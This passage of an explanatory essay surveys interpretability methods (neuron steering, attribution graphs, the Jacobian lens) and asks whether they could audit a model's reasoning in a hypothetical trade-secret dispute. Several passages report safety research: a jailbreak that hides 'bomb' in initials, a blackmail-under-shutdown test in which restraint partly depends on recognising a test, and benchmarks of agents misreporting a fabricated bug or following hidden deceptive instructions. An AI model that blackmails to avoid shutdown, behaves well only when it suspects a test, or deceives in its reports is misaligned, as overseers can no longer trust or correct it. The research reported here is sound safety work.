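The changes to single neurons were also larger. By the formulas in the paper, steering ten whole layers at strength 1.2 moved each layer's output by about 0.4 standard deviations, while changing a single neuron moved the output by 1.2 and changing ten moved it by about 3.8. Before each test, Liga and Yu tried a small change on every selected neuron and reversed its sign if it moved the margin in the wrong direction. A high success rate is not surprising with larger changes, a lower threshold and signs chosen in advance, and it doesn't show that these neurons have anything to do with morality.

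Liga and Yu report that steering left unrelated text untouched, since all 852 control outputs matched the unsteered ones exactly. The test setup may explain this match. They describe the steering code as "inert" on control prompts unless a mask marks the last position as active. If the mask kept steering inactive while the model wrote its control text, the outputs had to match. If steering was active, an exact match is still weak evidence, because a small shift in probabilities rarely changes which word is most likely. The neutral prompts did show measurable shifts, and the threshold of 0.078 came from them. A fair comparison would use the same measure and steering strength for moral and neutral sentences.

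It would also need random directions and random neurons as controls, with their sign chosen in the same preliminary step. Liga and Yu leave these for future work. Without them, we can't rule out that a random push of the same size would move the model from "wrong" towards "acceptable" just as often.

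## Tracing the steps from question to answer

Removing a concept can show that a model's answer depended on it, but not how the concept affected the answer. A model might rule for Pell because it classifies the bribe as improper means, or only because it favors the victim whenever a text mentions bribery. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers draw an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced which others in producing a particular output.

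Anthropic published the method in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes it, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024.

### A replacement for the neurons

Sparse autoencoders describe the activations at one point in a model but not how the model computed them. A transcoder is a similar network that approximates the neuron step. It predicts the step's output vector from its input vector, using a few active features from a large learned set.

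Features in an ordinary transcoder write only to their own layer. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the neuron output of that layer and every later one. With *x* for the stream at layer *ℓ*, the features *a* and the predicted neuron output *ŷ* are:

*a*(*ℓ*) = JumpReLU(*E*(*ℓ*) *x*(*ℓ*))

*ŷ*(*ℓ*) = *D*(1→*ℓ*) *a*(1) + … + *D*(*ℓ*→*ℓ*) *a*(*ℓ*)

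*E* and *D* are tables of learned weights, and JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. Training works as it does for a sparse autoencoder, with the error summed over all layers.

The cross-layer design shortens the paths through a graph. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders gave a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. Cross-layer transcoders reduced the chain to features in the first layer, and the average path length fell from 3.7 steps to 2.3.

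But the model may not have taken the shorter path. In a toy model with a known circuit, cross-layer transcoders turned a computation of several steps into a sum of single steps, and the penalty on active features encouraged this. In a legal case, a model that went from the bribe to "improper means" and then to "Pell" could appear to have skipped the legal category.

Researchers build a replacement model by swapping the transcoder in for all the neurons. Ameisen and colleagues tested one with 10 million features, built from an 18-layer research model. On prompts where the original model was right but less than 80 per cent confident, the replacement chose the same next token about 50 per cent of the time.

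That is too low to explain any particular answer, so they build a *local* replacement model for each prompt. They add back the transcoder's errors at each layer as "error nodes", and fix the attention weights and rescaling factors at their values from the original run. The output then matches the original exactly, but because the construction guarantees this, the match is not evidence that the two models work the same way.

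### Edges and pruning

With attention fixed, the input to each feature is a simple sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and error nodes. Each contribution is an edge in the graph:

edge from *s* to *t* = *a*ₛ × *w*ₛₜ

Here *a*ₛ is the activation of the earlier feature and *w*ₛₜ is how much one unit of it adds to the later feature's input, not counting routes through other features. Suppose a model has a feature for improper means, and it receives these contributions in *Pell v. Dorn*:

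| Source | Activation | Weight | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bribery | 3 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| Changing jobs | 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Buying a product | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Error node | | | 0.5 |

The edges add up to 3.0. If the threshold is 1, the feature is active at 3.0, mostly because of the bribe.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so researchers prune the graph. They drop the minus signs and scale the weights of the edges into each node so that they add up to one. Bribery's share of the input to improper means is then 2.4/4, or 0.6. If improper means supplies half the input to the answer "Pell", bribery's influence by this route is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. Researchers add up each node's influence along every route to the answer and keep the nodes with the most influence. Pruning typically removes about nine nodes in ten and reduces how much the graph explains by about 20 per cent.

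Without the minus signs, a lawyer can't tell from an influence score which side a factor favours. F16 should count against Pell, but its score would be the same if it counted in Pell's favour, so the lawyer has to go back to the original edges. Ameisen and colleagues mention setting negative edges to zero as an alternative, but this could remove the defendant's best factor from the graph.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

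Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin". The model could have worked out the state first or memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

The graph contained both routes. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for saying the name of a capital to activate features for saying "Austin". The graph also had direct edges from Dallas to Austin.

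The graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues then tested it on Haiku itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and Haiku named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "say a capital" features, Haiku gave completions that were not capitals.

In their best test, they replaced the Texas features with the California features from a matching prompt about Oakland, and Haiku answered "Sacramento". Merely disrupting the Texas features would be unlikely to produce the capital of the inserted state. Swapping in places that were not US states sometimes required a stronger intervention, perhaps because those features fit less naturally into this computation.

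Some of these checks are weaker than they look. Anthropic's procedure holds the activations before a chosen layer at the values the graph predicts, so effects on features in those layers automatically agree with the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore rely mostly on changes in the model's answer. Researchers also usually try several layers and report the one with the largest effect.

### A diagnosis

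The medical case is closer to law because the model has to decide which category a set of facts falls under. Haiku read about a 32-year-old woman, 30 weeks pregnant, with severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and mildly raised liver enzymes. Asked which other symptom to check for, it answered "visual disturbances", a sign of preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy.

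The prompt does not mention preeclampsia, but features for it were active. Their strongest input came from features for pregnancy, followed by features for blood pressure. The preeclampsia features activated features for other symptoms of the condition, including the one in Haiku's answer. Features for an alternative diagnosis, gallbladder and bile-duct disorders, were also active. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the preeclampsia features, Haiku's most likely answer changed to decreased appetite, which fits the alternative diagnosis.

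This is good evidence that Haiku used a diagnosis it had not written down, but weaker evidence that it applied the medical criteria. Preeclampsia requires high blood pressure, and an edge shows only how much blood pressure contributed for this patient. The same graph could come from a model that treats high blood pressure as one sign among several and would still identify preeclampsia as a likely diagnosis without it. To find out, a researcher would have to change the patient's blood pressure and run the model again.

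In another case, a sensible answer lacked a clear basis. A 45-year-old man had fatigue, shortness of breath and swollen ankles, and Haiku suggested asking about chest pain. Features for heart failure received input from the symptoms, as expected. Features for acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart, also promoted the answer but received only weak input from any symptom. Lindsey and colleagues could not tell whether the model was weighing the two diagnoses. Similarly, if a legal graph had a strong "misappropriation" feature with no clear input from the facts, a lawyer could not tell how the model was reasoning.

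### Working backwards from a suggested answer

In a third case, Haiku had to calculate cos(23423), which it cannot do directly, and then multiply the result by 5. The user claimed to have worked out by hand that the final answer was 4. Haiku wrote out its steps and gave the cosine as 0.8.

In the graph, features for the suggested 4 combined with features for dividing by 5 and led to the answer 0.8. Suppressing any of these features moved Haiku away from that answer. When the researchers changed the user's suggestion, Haiku's working consistently ended at the new number. In a comparison case that required the square root of 0.64, the graph showed a real calculation, and a wrong suggestion did not change the final answer.

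If a lawyer writes "I think Dorn wins," a model could produce an opinion in the same way, choosing facts to support that conclusion. Still, Lindsey and colleagues describe the example as somewhat artificial, and they had a clear guess about the mechanism before they investigated it. The graph also doesn't show why Haiku attended to the suggestion.

### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published cases come from that quarter. They write that even in these cases, the graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model does.

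Some of the computation is missing because transcoders are inaccurate. The largest one for Haiku had 30 million features, with about 235 active per token, and a reconstruction error of 21.7 per cent. Error nodes have no inputs, so researchers cannot trace a path back past one. In one graph from the 18-layer model, features and tokens supplied 80 per cent of the input to the nodes that mattered, but only 61 per cent of the influence on the answer came from the prompt through features alone. When someone asked Haiku for password-stealing software in garbled spelling, nearly every node on the garbled words was an error node, and the researchers could not trace why it refused.

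The graphs also leave out how the model decides where to attend, because the method holds the attention weights fixed. Haiku was asked when the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B, and answered "B". In the graph, this answer traced back to the letter B in the list of options, not to anything about 1945. The model apparently picked the right option through attention. Graphs of multiple-choice legal questions would probably be just as uninformative.

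The standard graph also leaves out inactive features, although a feature's inactivity can matter. Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default, and familiar names suppress them. In *Pell v. Dorn*, a feature for F25 should be inactive, so it would not appear in the graph unless the researcher knew to add it.

Finally, people have to label and group the features. No single feature was active on all twelve prompts that Haiku completed with the word "during", so researchers group related features into "supernodes" such as "Texas". They do this by hand because the automatic methods they tried were inadequate. Features are easy to mislabel even in arithmetic, where the researchers could check each one on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. From text examples alone, they had thought one feature was for sums ending in 5, when it was for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending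 in 9. F16 and F25 are at least as easy to confuse.

### New tools

Several later projects address these problems. *circuit-tracer*, a free library, computes and displays graphs and lets users test them by changing features. Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen report that it initially supported Gemma 2 2B and a small Llama model, and later Qwen3-4B. *CLT-Forge* (2026) is a library for training cross-layer transcoders. Jin and Harrasse report in *Towards a Causal Mechanistic Understanding of Language Models* that it can train one with 1.5 million features for Llama 3.2 1B on eight GPUs.

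Language models can now do some of the grouping. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) gave a model the feature descriptions and asked it to form supernodes. For 97 of 100 prompts about capitals, the model produced a group for the intermediate step, such as Texas. This is encouraging, but the researchers knew in advance what the intermediate step should be. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) groups features by both what activates them and what they influence later, which could help to keep F16 and F25 apart.

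Tracing also works without transcoders. Arora and colleagues repeated one of the Claude case studies using the ordinary neurons of Llama 3.1 8B and got similar results. Using neurons requires no extra training and introduces no reconstruction error, though Ameisen and colleagues, as described earlier, found them much harder to interpret than transcoder features. Tigges and colleagues use tracing to separate the roles of a single neuron. They group the occasions when it is active by which earlier neurons drove it and which later ones used its output. One neuron mainly associated with Colorado had a rare second role related to tornadoes.

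*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) instead trains new models in which most weights are zero, so that each part has few connections. It argues that transcoders hide computations nobody fully understands, and that the resulting circuit may partly reflect the researcher's choice of building blocks. However, the simple circuits belong to specially trained models, and the models people consult about law are not built this way.

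In July 2025, Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* published a method that explains attention weights in terms of pairs of features and adds these explanations to the graph.

Long answers remain difficult to trace because each graph explains one token, and a legal opinion has hundreds. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) traces selected tokens in a model's written reasoning and combines the results into one small graph per sentence. The aim is to find sentences that don't match the computation behind them.

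### Legal and moral judgments

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published an attribution graph of a legal judgment or of a single moral verdict. In the closest legal study, Onami and colleagues ranked neurons by their importance for legal questions but did not trace how one affected another.

Of the published graphs, those of refusals come closest to showing a model apply a norm. When a user asked Haiku how to make a bomb, features for "bomb" and "make" activated features for making a bomb. These activated features for dangerous weapon requests, then for harmful requests in general, and finally the "I" that begins a refusal. Like a legal argument, this sequence moves from facts to a category to a consequence. But when a user hid the word in the initials of other words, Haiku wrote "BOMB" letter by letter without activating the category, and began to comply. A model can evidently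 write out a fact without applying its own rule to it.

Models often rate other models' answers, and *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) traces such ratings. It starts from a run on altered input and restores the original connections a few at a time. In 21 of 25 combinations of model and task, restoring 200 or fewer connections recovered nearly all of the difference in the rating, and in one case five were enough. Such a small set of connections may carry a finished score to the output without including the reasons for it.

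The most careful work on moral judgment looks for components that many answers share. In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) wrote pairs of short phrases that differ in one to three tokens, such as comforting versus mocking a crying child. Some pairs differ morally, others differ in prudence, manners, taste or the quality of evidence, and a third group describes good or bad things without judging anyone's conduct. Five people who did not know the intended categories checked the pairs, and 227 pairs passed.

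In each of 14 models, the researchers had found ten attention heads that changed the moral answer when they copied the heads' output from one version of a phrase to the other. These heads mattered about as much for the other norms. Their share of the total effect on moral pairs, divided by their share on the other normative pairs, was 1.00 when the prompt included the word "morally" and 0.90 when it didn't. On an existing set of ethical scenarios, removing these heads reduced the difference between the models' responses to acceptable and unacceptable conduct by 37 to 39 per cent, compared with 1 to 3 per cent for ten random heads.

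The models could still tell the standards apart. When asked what a phrase was "a matter of", they preferred the annotators' category 81 to 92 per cent of the time. But in the eight models where Liga and colleagues tested it, this information had little effect on the verdict. In seven of them, removing or exchanging the direction for the moral category weakened the preference for the morally better phrase by only 2 to 11 per cent. The moral standard is present and slightly used, but most of the effect the researchers traced comes from a general evaluation of good and bad.

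If models judge legal disputes in the same way, which nobody has tested, they could often be right for the wrong reason. General disapproval of bribery is enough to find for Pell. But that shortcut would give the wrong answer if Dorn had lawfully hired Pell's engineer at a higher salary and learned nothing secret, because this may look disloyal but is not misappropriation.

Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct*, recorded which labelled neurons were prominent on 54 moral prompts. About 5 per cent had labels related to ethics. They changed no activations, and they note that a small share of such labels doesn't show that ethics plays a small role.

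### A graph for *Pell v. Dorn*

The question for the model should be "Did Dorn misappropriate a trade secret?", with "yes" or "no" as the answer. If it asked who should win, the model would have to repeat a name from the prompt, and the graph might show little more than an edge from "Pell" to "Pell". A graph that leads to "yes" for the right reasons would need these connections:

| Connection | What the law requires | Sign of a mistake |
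|---|---|---|
| Bribery → improper means | Positive | Bribery leads straight to "yes" |
| Security measures → secrecy | Positive | No connection |
| Could be reverse engineered → secrecy | Negative, but open to weighing | Strong enough to settle the case alone |
| Could be reverse engineered → improper means | None | Negative, as if Dorn had done it |
| Secrecy and improper means → "yes" | Both necessary | Either one is enough |

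The last row needs more than one graph, because positive edges from secrecy and improper means would look the same whether the model requires both or just adds them up. A researcher would have to remove each in turn. If the model requires both, its answer should change from "yes" to "no" each time.

The other rows allow a test like the swap of Texas for California. The researcher takes the features for reverse engineering from a version of the case in which nobody can open the valve without destroying it, and puts them into the original run. Secrecy should become stronger and improper means should stay the same. If improper means also becomes stronger, the model had been treating the possibility of reverse engineering the valve as an excuse for what Dorn actually did.

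Gemma 2 2B is a practical place to start. *circuit-tracer* supports it, and Zhang and Ashley have listed a sparse-autoencoder feature in the model for every CATO factor, with different features for F16 and F25. Those features would still need to be matched to transcoder features, and a model this small may not answer the question correctly.

The hardest thing to trace would be who did what. The model has to connect the bribe with Dorn and the locked drawings with Pell, and it probably does much of this through attention. A standard graph could therefore show that bribery led to "yes" without showing whether the model attributed the bribe to the right person. Swapping the parties' roles in the text would test this. The researcher should also change the order in which the text names them and trace the case again, because the route may change even when the answer doesn't. *Finding Interpretable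 Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) found that GPT-2's circuits for a simple task with two names depended heavily on which name came first.

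## Translating a model's unspoken steps into words

Researchers have to build a new attribution graph for every answer and work out what each feature in it stands for. A quicker approach is to translate an activation directly into words. If a model classifies Dorn's bribe as improper means before it answers, the word "improper" might be readable from its activations even though it appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

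In July 2026, a team at Anthropic published the Jacobian lens, a tool for translating a model's unspoken steps into words, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026). For any activation, the lens lists the words that the activation makes the model more likely to write, now or later. Natural language autoencoders and activation oracles produce whole sentences but require more compute.

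### From the logit lens to the Jacobian lens

The logit lens, which dates from 2020, takes a model's final step, in which it scores every vocabulary entry, and applies it to a vector *h* from an earlier layer, as if the layers in between did nothing:

logit lens(*h*) = softmax(*W* norm(*h*))

Here *W* has one row of numbers per vocabulary entry, norm is the model's usual rescaling, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The method works fairly well in late layers, but in earlier layers the top words are often gibberish because the model uses different directions for the same concepts.

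The Jacobian lens first converts the vector into the form that the last layer uses. Gurnee and colleagues obtain the conversion by measuring how small changes spread through the model:

1. They run the model on an ordinary text and choose a layer and a token position.
2. They compute how fast each number in the final layer's vectors, at that position and all later ones, changes when each number in the chosen activation changes slightly. These rates form a table called a Jacobian. For vectors of 4,096 numbers, it has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns.
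3. They average the tables over positions and over 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each, which leaves one matrix *J* per layer.
4. To read a new activation, they multiply it by *J* and then apply the model's usual final step.

lens(*h*) = softmax(*W* norm(*J* *h*))

Averaging over a thousand unrelated texts helps isolate an activation's general tendency to make the model write a word from effects specific to one text. In *Pell v. Dorn*, for example, an activation for bribery may raise the probability of "Pell" only because Pell is the victim in this case. Such effects largely cancel out in the average.

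Suppose vectors have only two numbers, and in the final vector the first number is the score for "secret" and the second is the score for "bribe". At a middle layer, *J* has the rows (0, 3) and (1, 1), and a text produces the activation (3, 1). The logit lens uses the activation unchanged, so "secret" scores 3 and "bribe" scores 1. The Jacobian lens first multiplies the activation by *J*, so "secret" scores 0 × 3 + 3 × 1 = 3 and "bribe" scores 1 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 4, which puts "bribe" ahead of "secret".

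Each word therefore has its own fixed direction at each layer, here (0, 3) for "secret" and (1, 1) for "bribe". *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) shows that the lens ranks words only by the dot product of the activation with each word's direction. The lens is in effect a linear probe for every word in the vocabulary, built without labelled training texts.

*J-Space* (2026), an independent explainer, compares the two lenses on Gemma 3 4B, a small open model with 34 layers, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The logit lens showed "spider" among the top words only after layer 26. The Jacobian lens showed "spiders" at layer 21 and ranked it first from layer 22 to 24.

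Gurnee and colleagues also tested the tuned lens, which learns a conversion for each layer by trying to predict the model's final output. It tended to skip the intermediate step and show the eventual answer. On six sets of prompts with a known intermediate concept, the Jacobian lens recovered the concept most reliably, although it was the worst of the three at predicting the next token. The Jacobian lens's word lists made sense from about 38 to 92 per cent of the way through the layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5. After that they mostly showed the word the model was about to write.

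### The J-space and the coordinate swap

A vocabulary has many more entries than a vector has dimensions, so a researcher could write almost any activation as a combination of word directions, but that combination would mean little. Gurnee and colleagues therefore allow only combinations of a few directions, usually no more than 25, with zero or positive weights. The J-space is the set of all such combinations, and an activation's J-space part is the nearest vector in that set.

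In the middle layers, about 25 word directions typically improved the approximation more than random directions did. Together they accounted for at most 10 per cent of the variation in activations. Much of the remaining variation seems to concern grammar and bookkeeping, such as whether a digit begins a page range.

However, 25 words do not amount to 25 separate ideas. After reading only "shark" in a list of animals, the model had "whale", "fish" and "ocean" among its top words. When it read a list of unrelated words, only about six of them were present at any one time across all the middle layers, and only one or two in a single layer. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) suggest in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that the contents may be closer to a single "state of mind" than to dozens of independent items.

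This makes the lists harder to use for checking legal reasoning. The word "reverse" could appear while a model reads about any trade secret, whether or not anyone could take the product apart. A dispute with seven or eight separate factors might also exceed what the J-space can hold at one position, although the model could still use attention to retrieve facts from earlier in the text.

To find out whether a word's direction affects the answer, Gurnee and colleagues exchange it with another word's direction. They first write the activation as

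*h* = *a* *v*₁ + *b* *v*₂ + *r*

where *v*₁ and *v*₂ are the two word directions and *r* is at right angles to both. They then swap the two amounts and leave *r* alone:

*h*′ = *b* *v*₁ + *a* *v*₂ + *r*

Suppose the direction for "spider" is (1, 0, 0), the direction for "ant" is (0.6, 0.8, 0), and the activation is (3.6, 0.8, 5). The activation is then 3 parts spider, 1 part ant and a remainder of (0, 0, 5). Swapping the two amounts and keeping the remainder gives (2.8, 2.4, 5). The method has to solve for both amounts together because the directions overlap. The dot product of the original activation with the "ant" direction is 2.8 rather than 1, because the spider part contributes 1.8.

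### Swapping the intermediate step

Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". The word "spider" is in neither the prompt nor the answer, but it appears in the lens at middle layers. When the researchers swapped "spider" for "ant", the answer changed to "6".

They repeated this on 50 two-step questions, replacing each intermediate concept with a random one of the same kind. The answer that fitted the new concept became the model's first choice in 54 per cent of trials on Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

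In Sonnet 4.5, swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17 per cent earlier than swapping the answers directly, which suggests that the model used the concept before it had computed the answer. If the concept swap worked only because the direction for "spider" contains a little of the direction for "8", both swaps should take effect at the same depth.

Other representations of the same concept might matter just as much, so Gurnee and colleagues also built probes without using the lens. For each intermediate concept, such as China, they averaged activations over prompts that hint at it in different ways, then subtracted the average over all concepts. They split each probe's direction into its J-space part and the rest, and repeated the swaps on 90 two-step questions.

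| What they swapped | Answers that changed as predicted (%) |
|---|---|
| The two word directions | 60 |
| The probe's J-space part | 61 |
| The rest of the probe | 28 |
| The rest of the probe, with the concept's J-space values held fixed | 6 |

The last row shows that the rest of the probe had most of its effect through the J-space. When later layers could no longer write the new concept there, the answer rarely changed.

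The J-space part typically made up only 10 to 15 per cent of the probe's variation. This matters for the legal probes described earlier, because a probe for F16 could have an almost perfect AUC while mostly reading the part of the activation that has little influence on the verdict. Researchers could check this by splitting the probe's direction in the same way.

Opus 4.5 correctly completed the multi-step calculation "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" with 49. The lens's top word was 21 about 71 per cent of the way through the layers, 42 roughly eight percentage points later, and 49 only at the end. A person would do the sum in the same order. Patching experiments showed that the values mattered at the same depths.

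A legal category has to support many conclusions, so the most relevant test is whether swapping one concept for another changes the answers to several questions. In an example from Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), the researchers swapped "France" for "China" and asked for the capital, language, continent and currency. The model answered Beijing, Chinese, Asia and yuan.

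That was one of the better cases. In the full test, with 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, Gurnee and colleagues got the predicted answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. At normal strength, swaps succeeded in 42 of 48 trials with countries and in none of the 48 with numbers. Most failures involved concepts that the lens had barely detected before the swap. A failed swap is therefore weak evidence that a model didn't use a concept, because the word's direction may be a poor match for the one the model uses.

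A researcher could run the same test on *Pell v. Dorn* by swapping "bribe" for "purchase" and asking the model whether Dorn used improper means, whether Dorn is liable, and whether Pell had a trade secret. The first two answers should change to "no", and the third should stay the same. If the third changed too, the model would be treating the bribe as evidence of secrecy, which would be a legal error.

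### One concept in four tasks

In another experiment, the researchers gave the model a short passage in Spanish without naming the language. They asked it to name the language, answer a question that depended on the language, continue the passage, or say whether the passage switched languages partway through. They then replaced "Spanish" with "French".

| Task | Before the swap | After the swap |
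|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in the language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Detect an inserted French sentence | Yes | Yes |

Across eight passages, the language's name was about equally readable in all four tasks. The swap changed nearly every answer in the first two tasks and had almost no effect on the other two. The model could still write Spanish after the swap, so it must have used some other representation of Spanish to do so.

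In a related experiment, the model continued 11 passages with lines of fixed width. This requires some count of the characters in a line, but no numbers appeared in the lens. Numbers did appear when the model was asked how long a line was. Swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties changed one answer from "46" to "65", but didn't change where the model broke its lines.

An experiment on a legal model has to test the model on the same task the lawyer gives it. Suppose researchers can read the word "confidential" from the model's activations while it drafts an opinion, and replacing that representation with another changes the model's answer to "Was the information confidential?" The draft itself could still depend on a different representation, or on familiar phrasing from other opinions.

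### Removing the whole J-space

Gurnee and colleagues then removed the ten strongest word directions at every position, across a band of layers. They kept the direction for any word among the ten most likely next tokens, so that the removal would not simply stop the model from writing its answer.

Accuracy on two-step questions fell to nearly zero with the widest band. Sonnet 4.5 still did about as well as before on multiple-choice knowledge questions, on judging whether a text was positive or negative, and on finding an answer in a passage. But it did much worse than the unmodified Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, on summaries, translation, analogies and sonnets. It did much better on grade-school mathematics when it wrote out its steps than when it had to answer immediately, presumably because the text then contained the intermediate results.

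If legal questions follow the same pattern, a model could answer a multiple-choice bar exam largely without the J-space but would need it to give an immediate verdict on a set of facts. This is only a guess. Gurnee and colleagues call the tasks a model can still do without the J-space "automatic", but they can't predict which tasks those will be. For example, factual recall suffered when the model had to write an answer to a trivia question but not when it chose from a list.

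### Moral words and moral conduct

The lens has also provided evidence that a model may behave well partly because it suspects a test. In one test scenario, Sonnet 4.5 manages a company's email and learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down that day. Before the model wrote anything, the lens showed "leverage" and "threat", but also "fake" and "fictional". The model attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs. When the researchers removed the directions for words such as "fake", "scenario" and "simulation", it attempted blackmail in 13.

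Some of the model's original restraint apparently depended on recognising a test, but not all of it, because the model still refused on ethical grounds in most of the other 167 runs. Neel Nanda, who leads language-model interpretability at Google DeepMind, reviewed the work at Anthropic's invitation. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (Nanda, 2026), he offers a less interesting explanation for the change. Removing these directions may just stop the model from writing that the scenario is a test, and what a model writes in its reasoning affects what it does. The model wrote this in 71 per cent of runs before the removal and 3 per cent afterwards.

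Gurnee and colleagues also tried to change the J-space by training the model. They reasoned that if a model thinks with words it is disposed to write, teaching it to write about ethics should change its behaviour even when nobody asks it to discuss ethics.

The researchers had Haiku 4.5 work on 10,000 tasks and interrupted each one at a random point with a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" Haiku answered using 20 principles from Anthropic's constitution, the company's statement of the values it wants its models to have. The researchers then removed the principles and trained the model to produce the same answer from the task and the question alone. The training included no examples of better behaviour on the tasks themselves.

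The researchers tested the trained model on two benchmarks without asking it to reflect. In one, an agent has failed to find a software bug and secretly inserted one, and the model has to write a progress report. The other has 100 role-plays with a hidden deceptive instruction, such as one telling a legal assistant to exaggerate legal risks to increase fees. Another model scored the answers from 0 (full disclosure) to 1 (active deception). The researchers then removed the directions for ethical and reflective words that had become more active after training.

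| Average deception score | Original model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated bug | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| Fabricated bug, ethical words removed | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Hidden instruction | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| Hidden instruction, ethical words removed | 0.48 | 0.23 |

Removing the words cancelled most of the improvement on the fabricated bugs but didn't affect the original model, so general damage probably doesn't explain the result. The result on the second benchmark is less clear, because the removal also made the original model more deceptive. In both cases, the researchers picked the words using the same prompts they then used to measure the effect, and new prompts would be a better test.

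By the standard used here, the trained model *uses* words such as "honest" and "ethical", at least on the first benchmark. It is harder to tell whether it uses them correctly, because honesty clearly called for disclosure in both tests. But the law required Pell's engineer to keep the drawings secret. If training had only made the model favour disclosure in general, it would do well on these benchmarks but give the engineer bad advice.

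### Replications on other models

Nanda, with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, repeated many of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. They used only 25 texts to compute *J*, which the original results suggest is enough. The results with foreign languages and misspelled words replicated, both for reading the intermediate concept and for swapping it. The results with poetry and arithmetic did not, which Nanda thinks could be due to mistakes in the replication or to a weaker model.

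On two-step facts, swapping the final answer worked better than swapping the intermediate concept, although the results had first looked like a modest success. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy and involved pairs such as France and Paris, whose directions are so closely related that swapping "France" would partly swap "Paris". The best evidence that the J-space carries intermediate steps therefore still comes from Claude models, whose activations outsiders cannot inspect.

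Nanda is nevertheless convinced by the main claim that models keep some intermediate results in a form that many later computations can use. He thinks the lens is better for suggesting explanations than for confirming them, and he expects many false positives.

*J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, by a self-described beginner, reports a complete failure. On the smallest GPT-2 model, the logit lens recovered the next token better than the Jacobian lens at all 11 layers. Gurnee and colleagues had found the same, and they take this as a sign that their lens shows intermediate steps rather than the output. The logit lens also better predicted tokens up to five places ahead, which is more of a problem for the Jacobian lens because it averages over future positions. But GPT-2 is far smaller than the models in the original experiments, and the replication did not test hidden intermediate concepts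 or swaps.

Both lenses tend to give higher scores to more common words. One part of the score, which the lenses share, has a correlation of 0.66 with the logarithm of the word's frequency. A rare legal term could therefore rank below common words that matter less to the case.

### Legal concepts that need a phrase

The lens can name only concepts that are single entries in the model's vocabulary. It shows "blackmail" as "black", and "prompt injection" as two unconnected words. Most legal terms in this dispute are phrases, such as "trade secret", "improper means" and "reverse engineering".

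Even a perfect list of words would omit the relations between them. The words "bribe", "engineer", "secret" and "reverse" fit a case in which Dorn bribed Pell's engineer and could have taken the valve apart, but they fit equally well if Pell did the bribing, or if Dorn actually took the valve apart. A reader could not tell F16 from F25 using the list. Gurnee and colleagues describe this as a limitation of the lens and suspect that models combine concepts in ways that a list cannot show.

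Vocabulary varies between models. Qwen's includes whole Chinese phrases as single entries. Nanda and his co-workers found that entries meaning "what does it mean" appeared when the model read ambiguous sentences. When they steered the model away from these entries, it recognised puns less often. These preliminary results suggest that models have such concepts even where an English vocabulary has no single entry for them.

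Gurnee and colleagues offer two extensions. For the template lens, Claude writes short passages that lead up to a chosen word or phrase without using it. The researchers average the model's activations at the end of those passages and compute a direction:

*t* = (Σ + *λI*)⁻¹ (*μ*ₚ − *μ*)

Here *μ*ₚ is the average for the phrase and *μ* is the average over all the phrases. Σ measures how activations vary across the passages, and multiplying by the inverse gives less weight to patterns that vary a lot anyway. The term *λI* keeps the calculation stable.

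The team built templates for about 12,700 common words and tested them on 126 two-step questions whose intermediate concepts were one to four tokens long. The Jacobian lens became much less accurate as the concepts got longer, while the template lens's accuracy stayed about the same. Swapping the template for Tchaikovsky with the one for Beethoven changed the model's answer about the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from Russian to German. However, the template lens sometimes shows the final answer instead of the intermediate concept, as the tuned lens does, and some words rank highly almost everywhere for no apparent reason.

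A researcher could build one template for "could be reverse engineered" and another for "was reverse engineered". Each would detect when the model is about to write the phrase, which is not quite the same as detecting when it represents the fact. Testing the templates on the contrastive passages described earlier, which keep the words and change the facts, would show how much the two differ.

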